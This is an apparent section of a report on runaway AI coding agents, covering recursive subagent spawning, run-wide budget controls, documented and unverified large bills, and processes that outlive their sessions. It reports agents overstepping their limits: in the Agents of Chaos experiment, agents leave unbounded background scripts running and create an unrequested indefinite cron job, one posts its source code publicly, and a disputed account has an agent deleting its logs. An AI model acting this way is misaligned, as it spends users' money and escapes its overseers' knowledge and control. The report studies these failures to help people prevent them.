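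But the software can't easily measure whether a subtask is "less than the whole task". An agent could say that it will check the result and hand over everything else, and its subagent could say the same. Even if each agent really kept 1% of the remaining work, 37% of the original task would be left after 100 levels. To guarantee that the spawning stops, the rule needs to set a fixed minimum amount of work that each agent must keep, and the software needs a way to verify that the agent kept it.

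The exemptions are a more serious problem. The rule doesn't apply to the first agent, which is reasonable because there is only one, or to read-only exploration agents, which can't spawn. It also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work into parallel tasks for several subagents. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt this case because sibling tasks, they argue, don't create nested chains of delegation.

Each agent created by a parallel split can split its own task again. One of Volt's tools launches a full agent for each item in a list, and those agents can use the same tool. Suppose an agent gives the whole task to each of two subagents, perhaps to compare their answers, and both subagents do the same. Every launch is a parallel split, which the rule exempts, so the rule never applies. After twelve layers of launches there are 8,191 agents, including the first.

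Applying the rule to parallel splits as well would ensure that the tree ended, but not that it stayed small. Suppose an agent with 13 files gives each of two subagents 12 of them, and those subagents do likewise until each agent at the bottom has one file. Every subagent receives fewer files than its parent had, as the rule requires, yet the tree again contains 8,191 agents. The tree stays small only if the pieces don't overlap. In that case, dividing n files produces at most 2n − 1 agents, or 25 for the 13 files.

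Sensible splits usually have separate pieces. Ehrlich and Blackman give the example of an agent for each code repository launching an agent for each file. They report no infinite recursion when using nested splits and suggest that this is because each level works on a smaller unit. They also saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation on a benchmark of reasoning over long texts. But this doesn't show that the rule is enough, because the result would be the same if the model seldom tried to pass on its whole task.

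The rule is still useful because it blocks a specific mistake at little cost. It doesn't replace a limit on total agents or spending.

### One budget for the whole run

Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source system described in a 2026 article, to limit spending across an entire run, including every subagent's model calls. Each call carries the run's identifier, and the system adds the call's cost to a shared ledger.

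A thin layer of code sits between the agents and the model provider. Before each call, it checks how much the run has spent and decides whether to allow, change or refuse the call. Microsoft used ordinary program logic for this decision because it didn't want the model that was overspending to decide whether to stop.

One rule calculates the most the next call could cost. Suppose a run has 10 cents left, and the next call will read 12,000 tokens and may write up to 2,000. At Sol's uncached prices, the call could cost 12 cents. TokenOps can either lower the output limit to about 1,300 tokens or halt the run. Another rule acts earlier, when spending reaches about 80% of the budget, by switching to a cheaper model or telling the agent to answer with what it has. After a halt, the system refuses every later call in the run until a person resumes it.

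In Microsoft's first version, each process counted its own spending from zero, a bug that is easy to reproduce. In a test with a research agent and a summarizing agent in separate processes, the two could spend $4 on a run budgeted at $2 without either exceeding its limit. Likewise, 156 agents with private counters could spend $312. Microsoft fixed the bug by having all agents read and update the same ledger.

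By default, the fixed version can still go over budget when agents run in different processes. To avoid a delay before every call, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after the call. If 20 agents all read that $1 is left and each makes a $1 call, the run goes $19 over budget. TokenOps also offers a strict check, which reads the shared ledger before every call and adds a short network delay.

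Microsoft contrasts this with a monthly limit on an account or an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model. It says such a limit can't stop a runaway, but its own comparison lists several products that enforce key or team budgets while requests are being made. Those limits can eventually stop a runaway, though it may first use up money meant for every other job on the same key. Limits on steps, such as those in LangGraph and CrewAI, don't reliably cap spending, because one step can cost far more than another.

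Microsoft tested TokenOps on 27 runs and compared it with having no controls. Average spending fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents per run, and the number of runs that succeeded within the budget rose from 18 to 26. Part of that rise comes from enforcing the budget, since a run without controls can fail just by exceeding it. The runs were also very small, so the test is weak evidence of how TokenOps would perform on a tree of hundreds of agents. Microsoft points out that a cost limit doesn't check whether an answer is right, so some of the savings could come from worse answers.

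Codex gained a similar budget in June 2026. *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* (rka-oai, 2026) explains that every agent thread records its use in one ledger and that Codex aborts turns once the budget runs out. Users set the limit in tokens in their configuration file and can have Codex remind the model at intervals of how much is left.

Codex checks the ledger after a response rather than before a call. In *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) calls this a soft boundary because threads already waiting for a response finish it before they stop. With six subagents running, the run could exceed its budget by roughly six responses, which is small and predictable compared with what an unlimited tree of agents could use.

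Both systems can count only the calls that reach their ledgers. If an agent starts another copy of Codex from the command line, as in the bug report above, the new copy would probably begin with a fresh budget. TokenOps could count the new copy's model calls as part of the original run only if the new process received the run's identifier and sent those calls through the same layer of code.

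## Large bills attributed to runaway agents

Reports of runaway agents usually lead with a sum of money. This may be the amount actually charged or only an estimate from a token counter, and it is rarely clear from the headline which.

The best-documented bill is also the smallest. Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes in *AI makes mistakes, too* how OpenAI charged him just under $500 for a looping Codex agent. Another agent ran up a much larger bill on Amazon Web Services (AWS) while trying to scan a hobbyists' network called DN42. The blogger Lan Tian, who watched it happen, described the episode in May 2026 in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case study by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, about an accounting agent at an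 unnamed firm.

Two other stories have much weaker support. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports on a Codex run with 826 child tasks but names no user and links to no invoice or original post. The other story, which is often repeated, is that two agents ran up a $47,000 bill by talking to each other. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the article that told this story also promoted its author's product.

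The table grades the evidence for each case by its source. The evidence is strong if a named person describes their own charges, and fair if the account comes from someone with direct knowledge but the party that paid is anonymous. It is weak if the person giving the account had something to sell and no outside record supports the amount. A case is unverified if it can't be traced to anyone who was there. Over-provisioning means renting far more computing power than the job needs.

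| Date | System | Mechanism | Amount | Reported by | Billed or estimated | How it stopped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2026 | Codex desktop app | Loop | Just under $500 | Albergotti, the account holder | Billed, no refund | He saw the charges after a trip | Strong |
| May 2026 | Agent with access to an AWS account | Over-provisioning, made worse by retries | $6,531.30, later $1,894 | Lan Tian, an eyewitness | Billed, then reduced | Its operator shut it down after 24 hours | Fair |
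| Unknown, published September 2026 | Accounting agent | Loop | About $50,000 | Mandiant | Billed, as approximate cloud charges | Unknown | Fair |
| 2025 | Four LangChain agents | Loop between two agents | $47,000 | The engineer behind the system | Claimed as a bill, no invoice | The team shut it down | Weak |
| July 10, 2026 | Test version of Codex | Spawning | $78,000 | Cross | Estimated | Unknown | Unverified |

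### What made up each sum

OpenAI billed Albergotti $500 in about a hundred $5 charges, with more than 20 on some days. After a glitch erased his Codex chats, he reinstalled the app and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then kept reviewing the same data on a Mac Mini that he could reach only remotely. He was traveling in Europe with a poor connection and didn't check on it.

There is little doubt about the charges, but the cause is less certain. Albergotti asked Codex for an explanation, and its answer was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally". Codex had also written that prompt. Like the self-criticism in Garg's session, this is a model's account of its own mistake, and Albergotti doesn't mention any logs that would confirm it.

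The sum is also small for a loop that might have run for weeks. At the hourly cost calculated earlier for Relux Works' waiting parent agent, $500 would pay for about five to twelve hours. Albergotti's agent probably worked in bursts, or an allowance in his plan covered part of its use.

DN42 is a network on which volunteers practice running internet infrastructure. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that an AI agent planned to scan the network's addresses at 20 gigabits per second. It rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Cross thinks a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

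At Amazon's US list price of a little over $2 an hour each, the five oversized machines would cost about $260 a day, too little to explain the $6,531 bill. Cross attributes most of the bill to failed deployments. The agent had a template, a file that lists everything AWS should set up, and resubmitted it whenever a deployment ran into errors. Each attempt added more machines and more load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Even so, it would take around 125 of these machines running for a full day to reach $6,531, so other charges probably contributed.

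Network traffic may have contributed to the $6,531 bill. One section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and AWS charges customers for data that leaves its network. Some DN42 members may therefore have increased the bill on purpose once they realized they were dealing with an agent, which had no spending limit.

Cross's article wrongly names Lan Tian, an onlooker, as the agent's operator. The operator was the person behind the account JertLinc3522. One of the article's headings claims that the agent resisted shutdown, but the people it ignored were strangers in a chat channel who had no authority over it. It stopped when the operator shut it down. The article is also the source for AWS's reduction of the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

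According to Help Net Security, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 "high-cost" API calls in under an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds details from the same Mandiant report. The agent belonged to a global financial-services provider and was supposed to reconcile anomalies in a ledger. It encountered a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called failed, and it kept trying to force a correction.

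Something more than a simple loop seems to have been going on. The calls averaged about $3.33 each, which at $5 per million tokens would pay for reading roughly 670,000 tokens, nearly ten times the median in the production sessions described earlier. The agent also made a call every quarter of a second, and a single agent that waits for each reply can't work nearly that fast with prompts of that size. At the pace of Relux Works' parent agent, one turn every 17 seconds, 15,000 calls would take about three days.

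So either many copies of the agent were working at once, or most of the calls went to something other than a language model, perhaps a data service that charges per request. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill gives a breakdown. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a limit on model spending would not count charges from a data service.

The $50,000 also does not include all of the harm. The agent could write to the firm's billing databases, according to Churchill, and its loop disrupted live business transactions. Nobody has published an estimate of what the disruption cost.

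Cross writes that a single request to check a user interface led Codex to launch 826 child tasks, switch to a more expensive model and delete most of its own logs. This account remains unverified. The $78,000 total seems to have been calculated rather than charged. Cross says that local counters for 104 of the tasks showed about 147.9 billion tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's cached-input price of 50 cents per million, those tokens would cost about $74,000, which is suspiciously close to the total and leaves only $4,000 for the other 722 tasks.

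### Where the $47,000 came from

Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the post's author as an engineer named Teja Kusireddy, and ZenML lists the case under the name of a company, GetOnStack. Unlike the Codex case, this story has a named source, but none of these retellings includes an invoice or identifies the provider that sent one.

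In the story, a team deployed four agents built on LangChain to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two went back and forth for eleven days.

The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. They add up to $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the reported $47,000. If the loop ended in the fourth week, its eleven days fell almost entirely in weeks three and four, when the whole system cost $24,640. The $47,000 may include something else, such as the staff time to fix the problem, but ZenML describes it as the result of the loop.

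The versions also disagree on how the team found out. In *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed first-person repost by Data Party THU, the team watches the bill climb from week to week. ZenML says the loop ran undetected. Anhaia says the team learned of it from the monthly invoice, and RapidFlow Automation says they discovered it on a dashboard.

Retellings have also added details. Anhaia points out that the Medium post mentioned only four LangChain agents, and that Tech Startups gave each one a role, such as analysis or verification. Anhaia uses those roles anyway and adds that the verifier kept asking the analyzer to "please clarify section 3.2", a line that appears in neither ZenML's summary nor the repost.

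Both the spending rate and the mechanism are believable. In the fourth week the system cost about $1.83 a minute. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Anhaia uses for one of Anthropic's models, that buys about three calls of 200,000 tokens each minute, which two agents with long conversations could make. Hou and colleagues also found the same fault in published code, so Kusireddy's team may well have had a costly loop of this kind. The $47,000 figure is the weak part of the account. ZenML notes that nobody had independently validated GetOnStack's technical claims. The company was promoting a platform with automatic cost limits at the time.

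Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* (2026) gives the same sum in an unrelated and unverified story, in which 23 Claude Code subagents ran up $47,000 in 72 hours at an unnamed firm. The story ends with an offer to reserve a $29 cost-limiting tool. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* reports that a Claude Code loop in July 2025 cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, but this is also unverified.

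### Large bills with another explanation

The largest bill in this section was run up by Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that he posted a screenshot of his usage dashboard showing $1,305,088.81 for 30 days. The total covered 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests from about 100 Codex instances, which a team of three operated to review proposed code changes, look for security problems, sort out duplicate bug reports and write fixes. Steinberger was pleased with the bill, which OpenAI paid.

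Much of the total came from Steinberger's use of Codex's Fast Mode, which costs more. He estimated that the same work without it would have cost about $300,000. He made a great many requests of ordinary size, averaging about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents each, compared with $3.33 for each of the accounting agent's calls.

Steinberger spent about $1,800 an hour for a month, more than six times the rate of the DN42 agent. But he had chosen the jobs and could see the total, and his employer was willing to pay. He described the spending as research into how programmers would work if tokens cost nothing. A large bill alone therefore doesn't show loss of control. A later section discusses whether a payer is always in control.

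Steinberger's numbers give another reason to doubt the $78,000 Codex case. The 104 child tasks would have used about a quarter as many tokens as his hundred agents used in a month. The cost of those tokens also depends on how the user pays. Tom's Hardware puts the usage included in a $200 monthly Codex subscription at $5,000 to $6,000 at API prices. At that rate, 13 to 16 subscriptions, costing about $3,000 in total, could have covered $78,000 worth of tokens. Multiplying a subscriber's token count by API prices can therefore overstate the real cost 25 to 30 times.

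Heavy token use is routine at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that researchers typically use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. At the higher rate, a researcher uses the equivalent of Albergotti's bill in less than two hours. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values this use at API prices, so the figures measure consumption, not actual payments.

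Companies without their own models have less room for this. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use more tokens, and then capped spending per user. The overrun came from many people doing what the company had asked.

Theft can produce the largest unexpected bills. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) described large bills that all came from criminals using companies' accounts to run AI models, often to resell the access. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. These cases are newer than any in the table, and none involves a runaway agent.

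On a billing page, though, theft can look a lot like a runaway, and the owner would need the logs to tell whether a stranger or their own software had made the calls. The thief's calls cost about $2 each and arrived at about 17 a second, while the accounting agent's cost $3.33 and arrived at about four a second. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes another theft, from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. An attacker found an agent dashboard that METR had left exposed, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen credits at about $600,000.

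### Why the bills grew unseen

The loss before anyone reacts is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the delay. The table shows the loss at each rate for a one-day delay, assuming the agent would have kept running.

| Case | Spending per hour | Cost of a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, on a day with 20 charges | $4 | $100 |
| $47,000 story, fourth week | $110 | $2,630 |
| DN42 agent | $272 | $6,530 |
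| Steinberger's agents | $1,810 | $43,500 |
| Accounting agent | At least $50,000 | At least $1.2 million |

Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing lags roughly a day behind an agent's spending. The DN42 agent ran for 24 hours, so its operator could have checked the billing page several times and seen only a small part of the bill. Delays this long were tolerable when a person had to order each machine, because people make expensive mistakes more slowly.

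Model providers may report spending faster. Septim Labs claims that Anthropic's alert emails arrive 5 to 20 minutes after spending crosses a threshold, though it had a competing product to sell and may have overstated the delay. Even a 20-minute delay would have cost the accounting firm about $16,700.

Automatic top-ups caused Albergotti's problem. A prepaid balance limits spending as long as nothing refills it, because the provider stops serving requests when the credit runs out. With automatic top-ups, OpenAI sold him another $5 of credit each time, and he had never set a limit on how often this could happen. The small charges were also easier to miss, because $5 from a company whose product he used every week wouldn't look alarming on a card statement. He now advises readers to set a limit on their top-ups.

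After an alert is sent, somebody still has to read it, work out which agent is responsible and have a way to stop that agent. Albergotti was abroad and could reach the agent's machine only over a bad connection. Churchill argues that the accounting firm needed a check before each paid call, because a run that costs $50,000 in under an hour can be over before anyone opens the alert. Such a check is the kind of enforced limit on a whole run described in the previous section.

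In large organizations, the people who see the bill often work in a different department from the people who understand the agents. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint observes that "security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards", while finance staff rarely look at how an agent works. A security team may see nothing wrong in a loop, because the agent has valid credentials and each request is legitimate. Finance may attribute a higher total to increased use by staff, which is often correct, as it was at Uber.

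Refunds are uncertain and come too late to limit spending. AWS forgave most of the DN42 bill, but OpenAI gave Albergotti no refund, even though his bill was much smaller and OpenAI's own product had written the prompt. Providers seem more willing to give refunds when the error is in their own systems. Cross reports that OpenAI reset users' Codex limits three times after abnormal credit consumption in June 2026 and promised refunds after investigating overbilling in its Agent API that September. In the DN42 and Albergotti cases, the provider had supplied what the agent ordered, so any reduction was probably goodwill.

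Albergotti had Codex write his refund request and then relayed messages between Codex and OpenAI's customer-support chatbot. He didn't reach a human at the company until he contacted its press office.

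## Subagents and processes that outlive the task that launched them

Many of the processes that agents leave running make no model calls, so they add nothing to the bill. They use memory and processor time on the user's own machine, and people usually find them when the machine slows down. Others are subagents, which can keep making model calls that cost money.

### What happens when a parent process ends

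The operating system records the number of each process's parent, the process that started it. If the parent ends first, the child keeps running and the operating system gives it a new parent, normally process 1, which runs from boot until shutdown. Process 1 is launchd on macOS and systemd on most versions of Linux.

*Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a simple test. The user asked Cursor's agent to run `sleep 300`, a command that does nothing for five minutes, and then printed the machine's process tree, which showed the command below Cursor. When the user pressed the stop button and printed the tree again, the command was still running but appeared below systemd.

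Operating systems normally let a process keep running after the program that started it exits. Web servers and long downloads depend on this to survive when someone closes the window that started them. But it leaves the starting program responsible for ending its child processes, which it can't do if it crashes. The documentation for Ray, a system for spreading Python programs over many machines, warns of this in *Lifetimes of a User-Spawn Process*. On systems other than Linux, if a Ray worker dies, the processes started by the user's code keep running, and the user has to deal with them.

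### Orphans and zombies

Bug reports often use "zombie" for anything left running, but a zombie is a process that has already finished. When a process ends, the operating system frees its memory but keeps a small entry recording how it ended. The entry disappears when the parent process reads it or ends. Adobe's *Campaign*, a support note about the company's marketing software, explains that a zombie can't be killed because it has already terminated. The zombies in Adobe's case set off an alert but did no harm, and a daily restart cleared them.

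Large numbers of zombies can do harm because the operating system limits the number of process table entries. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum about the ChatGPT app for macOS, describes 4,901 zombies among the app's 4,913 child processes. The machine had begun failing to start new processes. The user killed the app, which made launchd the zombies' parent, and launchd cleared them.

An orphan is still running, so it can hold memory, use the processor, open network connections and start more processes. Killing the parent clears its zombies but can turn its running children into orphans, so the solution in the ChatGPT case could have left the other 12 processes running.

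### Four kinds of leftover

What a leftover process can do depends on whether it, or something it starts, calls a model.

| Kind | Example | What it uses | Agent activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert helper process | A server that lets an agent control a browser, waiting for requests | Memory | No |
| Busy process without AI | A test run that never finishes | Memory and processor time | No |
| Agent still calling a model | A subagent partway through its task | Tokens, plus whatever its tools use | Yes |
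| Scheduled job that starts an agent | An hourly check for new messages | Nothing between runs, then tokens | Yes |

A process's name isn't enough to classify it. A leftover Claude Code process belongs to an agent, but if that agent has finished and nothing will send it another message, the process is as inert as a browser server. A process can also change kind, for example when its agent finishes its turn.

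On Linux and macOS, an agent can schedule a job with cron, a program that reads a list of commands and the times to run them. Each job is one line in that list and has no running process between runs, so ending every process the agent started leaves the job in place. Restarting the machine normally gets rid of leftover processes, but cron starts again with the machine and reads the same list.

### Helper servers from Codex subagents

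The largest recorded pile-ups of leftover processes come from Codex. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) traces three issues in Codex's public bug tracker to the way it starts helper programs for its subagents. Most of these helpers are MCP servers, programs that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to give agents outside tools, such as control of a web browser.

When Codex starts a subagent, it opens a new session, which starts its own copy of every local MCP server in the user's settings. Each server usually takes two processes, one for the launcher and one for the server itself, so with five servers, each new subagent adds ten processes. When the subagent finishes, Codex ends any shell commands the subagent started but doesn't close its connections to the MCP servers, so the servers keep running even though they will get no more requests.

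In issue 12491, a user with five MCP servers in the Codex desktop app counted 1,319 zombie Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned processes of Node, the program that runs many MCP servers. Together they took up about 37 GB of memory and 40 GB of swap (disk space used as memory) on a machine with 64 GB of RAM. At ten processes per subagent, about 154 subagents would leave that many Node processes behind.

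Zombies hold almost no memory, so if the Codex processes really were zombies, the Node processes must account for nearly all of the 77 GB, or about 50 MB each. That is believable, since Vaughan puts a launcher at about 35 MB and a server at 30 to 65 MB. In that case the user had two separate faults, and only the orphaned Node processes were filling the memory.

Issue 17574 reported 791 processes using about 13.5 GB, from servers that build Apple software and control the Chrome browser. Issue 17832 reported 213 pairs of processes from Playwright, another browser tool, using 13.6 GB on a machine with 36 GB. Its title describes the leak as a regression after an earlier fix. Codex version 0.120.0 had also added some cleanup, but it covered connections from apps, not each subagent's servers.

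The memory grows in proportion to the number of subagents. Vaughan estimates that, at 35 MB per process, 20 subagents with three servers each would leave 120 processes and use 4.2 GB, and 100 subagents with five servers each would leave 1,000 processes and use 35 GB. So runaway spawning could exhaust a machine's memory as well as a budget, even if every agent finished its work properly.

Vaughan's description of the servers as orphans that the operating system has handed to process 1 doesn't quite fit the way Codex works. A Codex subagent is a conversation inside the main program, so the operating system would normally treat Codex as the parent of the servers, and Codex is still running. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user found that the servers shut down on exiting Codex. Vaughan's own advice to restart Codex between large batches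 of work also depends on this. Vaughan cites the 13.6 GB recovered by killing the Playwright processes as proof that they were orphans, but killing a process frees its memory whatever its parent is.

A helper can therefore be orphaned in two ways. The subagent that used it may end while the framework keeps running, or the whole framework may exit without ending its children. Only the second changes the helper's parent process ID, so a search for children of process 1 would miss many of the servers that Codex subagents leave running.

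Vaughan reproduces a proposed 11-line fix that closes a session's MCP connections when the session ends, and reports that the issues were still open on April 18, 2026. Codex has since changed how it cleans up local servers, so current versions may behave differently.

### Leftovers from Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's subagents can also outlive the session that launched them, according to SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, a page on a website that republishes bug reports. The page summarizes Claude Code issue 19045, in which subagent processes kept running after the parent session crashed, timed out, was stopped with Ctrl+C or exited normally. Because this happened even after a normal exit, it doesn't require a crash or interruption. SynapseAI's diagnosis isn't trustworthy, since it attributes the problem to the configuration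 of OpenClaw, a different program.

theQuert, in *cc-reaper*, a cleanup tool for Claude Code, describes a similar problem and links it to issue 20369. Subagents and MCP servers outlived their sessions on macOS and Linux, especially when the sessions ended abnormally. They often used 200 to 400 MB each and could add up to more than 7 GB over a day with several sessions. Some also used a lot of processor time. One MCP server went above 550%, which means it was keeping more than five processor cores busy.

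In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user reports that each use of a subagent left another copy of Claude Code running, until the machine ran out of memory and crashed. According to the user, the copies exited normally in an ordinary terminal, and Cursor's staff suspected the problem was in Cursor's terminal. Whether subagent processes exit may therefore depend on the terminal the framework runs in.

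*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes a case in which the Cursor editor's agent started a test that hung, tried to kill it and started another. When the user closed Cursor, several copies of the test were still running with high processor use and no terminal window attached. An agent is more likely than a person to leave such processes behind because it can start several replacements before a person would notice that the first test had hung.

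A Cursor user in *Possible memory leak with test command?* had the same problem with Vitest, a testing tool. Staff replied that the agent's background terminal processes didn't shut down properly after a session, a known issue that the team was working to fix. The agent had started Vitest in watch mode, which reruns the tests whenever a file changes and stays open until a person closes it. The user solved the problem by writing a new command that ran the tests without watch mode.

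Cursor also left MCP servers behind when it restarted. The user in *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart* started with no orphaned servers and had 42 after five restarts. These were inert, but they could still hold network ports, the numbered channels that programs use to receive connections. While an orphan holds the port that a database normally uses, a new copy of the server can't use it.

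*Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a fault in the company's programming tool Antigravity. The tool lists finished commands as still running, its stop and cancel buttons do nothing, and processes with high CPU use remain until the user force-quits them. The user warns that the agent may start the same commands again because they appear unfinished. Each repeat would keep the agent working and could leave another busy process.

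| Report | What remained | Kind | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex issues 12491, 17574 and 17832 | MCP servers | Inert helpers | Open in April 2026 |
| Claude Code issue 19045 | Subagents | Agents, activity unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Code issue 20369 | Subagents and MCP servers | Agents with activity unknown, and both inert and busy helpers | Unknown |
| Claude Code in Cursor's terminal | One copy of Claude Code per subagent | Agents, activity unknown | Unknown |
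| Cursor test runs | Tests started by the agent | Busy, without AI | Staff promised a fix for the fault in general |
| Cursor restarts | MCP servers | Inert helpers | Staff called it a known issue |
| Antigravity | `log` processes | Busy, without AI | Unknown |

All of these reports come from users, and a few of the diagnoses are guesses. In *Possible orphaned Python subprocess leak in Codex Desktop on macOS (Apple Silicon)* (2026), for example, a user found an orphaned Python process using about 99% of a processor core after a Codex session. The user inferred that Codex had started it, but another program could have. The general fault is still well supported, because users of several products describe it independently and Cursor's staff confirmed it in Cursor.

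### How long an orphaned agent keeps working

None of these reports shows that a leftover agent was still calling a model. They measure memory and processor time, and an agent uses little of either while it waits for a reply from the provider's servers. A subagent that is spending money can therefore look the same in a process list as one that finished hours ago. The user would have to check each process's network traffic or the provider's usage records to tell them apart.

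An ordinary subagent that loses its parent mid-turn will probably stop without intervention. It can finish the turn, but its reply has nowhere to go and nothing starts another turn, so the process sits idle. It may stop sooner if it needs permission to run a command and nobody is there to give it. But a long turn could still last for hours.

Three things can keep an agent running longer. The agent may be in a runaway loop, so its turn never ends. It may be in a mode like Codex's goal mode, which starts new turns automatically. Or something outside the agent, such as a scheduled job, may keep sending it work.

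OpenClaw's *Codex process recovery* is the best evidence that orphans of this kind can occur. OpenClaw can run its agents with Codex, which it starts as a separate process. That process can survive if the Gateway, the OpenClaw program that connects agents to messages and schedules, stops without cleaning up. OpenClaw now looks for such orphans when the Gateway starts and before it starts a new Codex process over the same kind of connection. The documentation treats this as a known hazard but doesn't establish that any of the orphans were in the middle of a turn.

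Some leftover agents still have a parent. In *CLI*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports finding about 40 tasks after leaving Cursor's command-line agent running overnight with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most appeared to be stalled subagents. The user couldn't reproduce the problem in a new session and hadn't seen it with xAI's Grok. Stalled subagents may use no tokens, but 40 unfinished tasks make it hard to see which are still working.

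### A conversation that lasted nine days

The best-documented case of continuing agent activity comes from an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw. Each had an owner who controlled its machine, but other people could also message it.

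Shapira and colleagues became interested in loops because of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. There was no infinite loop, because a person had been prompting the agents to write more every few messages. The researchers admit that the owner overreacted. They then tried to produce a real loop, with someone other than the owner making four attempts using Flux and another agent named Ash.

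In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the file system was stable, and then stopped.

The second request required Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor that file for changes, which could trap it in a loop because each check would change the file. Ash wrote two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. Ash itself didn't loop, but neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed problems including wasted resources and the difficulty of killing the scripts later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that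 could handle more files.

The scripts didn't call a model, so by themselves they belong with the busy processes without AI, even if they used little processor time. But the file they kept changing was `HEARTBEAT.md`. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw starts an agent turn and tells the agent to follow the checklist in that file. A script that added instructions instead of a timestamp could therefore have given the agent new work each time.

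For the third attempt, the researcher had Ash contact Flux to compare notes on their projects. Discord labeled Flux's messages with Flux's own user ID, and Flux began to treat its earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash described the mistake correctly but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange.

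In the fourth attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, which left neither agent with a reason to stop. The conversation lasted at least nine days. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote a reusable set of instructions for it. Flux also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

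By the time of writing, the conversation had used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the Relux Works parent agent read in a single turn. At $5 per million tokens, that is 30 cents. The count probably omits most of the text the models reread before each reply, because OpenClaw adds the agent's instruction files to the prompt on every turn. Even if the true total was a hundred times higher, the bill would have been about $30, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about duration than about cost.

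The loop also calls for some caution as evidence of autonomy, because the researchers wanted one and wrote instructions that would produce it. Shapira and colleagues report that scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, that people usually had to restart or prompt the agents, and that the agents rarely used scheduling to pursue goals unless told to. They don't say how many messages the long conversation contained, so it isn't clear how steadily the two agents worked.

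Still, the scripts and the cron job came from simple requests, and the agents made them permanent without asking. A cron job like Flux's could cost money unnoticed for a long time. The paper doesn't give the job's interval, but if such a job ran every 30 minutes and read 20,000 uncached tokens each time, it would use 960,000 tokens a day. At $5 per million tokens, that is $4.80 a day, or $144 over 30 days, even if no new messages ever arrived.

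Neither agent was an orphan during those nine days, because both had an owner who could shut down their machines, as the owner had done with Flux in the false alarm. But the conversation could continue without the owner knowing about it.

### Detached agents, and one that its user has forgotten

Some agents are meant to keep running after the window that started them closes. Anthropic's *agent view* describes the screen for monitoring several Claude Code sessions at once. A session keeps running after the user closes that screen, so the user can return to it later. Such a session is a detached agent, meaning that somebody deliberately started it to continue after its parent or its user's session ends. A remote task on a provider's servers can also be detached.

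A detached agent and an orphan can look identical because both run without an open window, and the operating system may show process 1 as the parent of either. A cleanup program that kills every child of process 1 could therefore destroy work a user was relying on. To tell the two apart, the program needs a record of who started the agent and how long it was meant to run, which the process list doesn't contain.

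Suppose a user starts a background session on Friday to repair some failing tests, closes the screen and forgets about it. On Monday the agent is still running, as Claude Code's background sessions are meant to. It isn't an orphan, because no parent was supposed to end it when the screen closed. The user can still open agent view, find the session and stop it.

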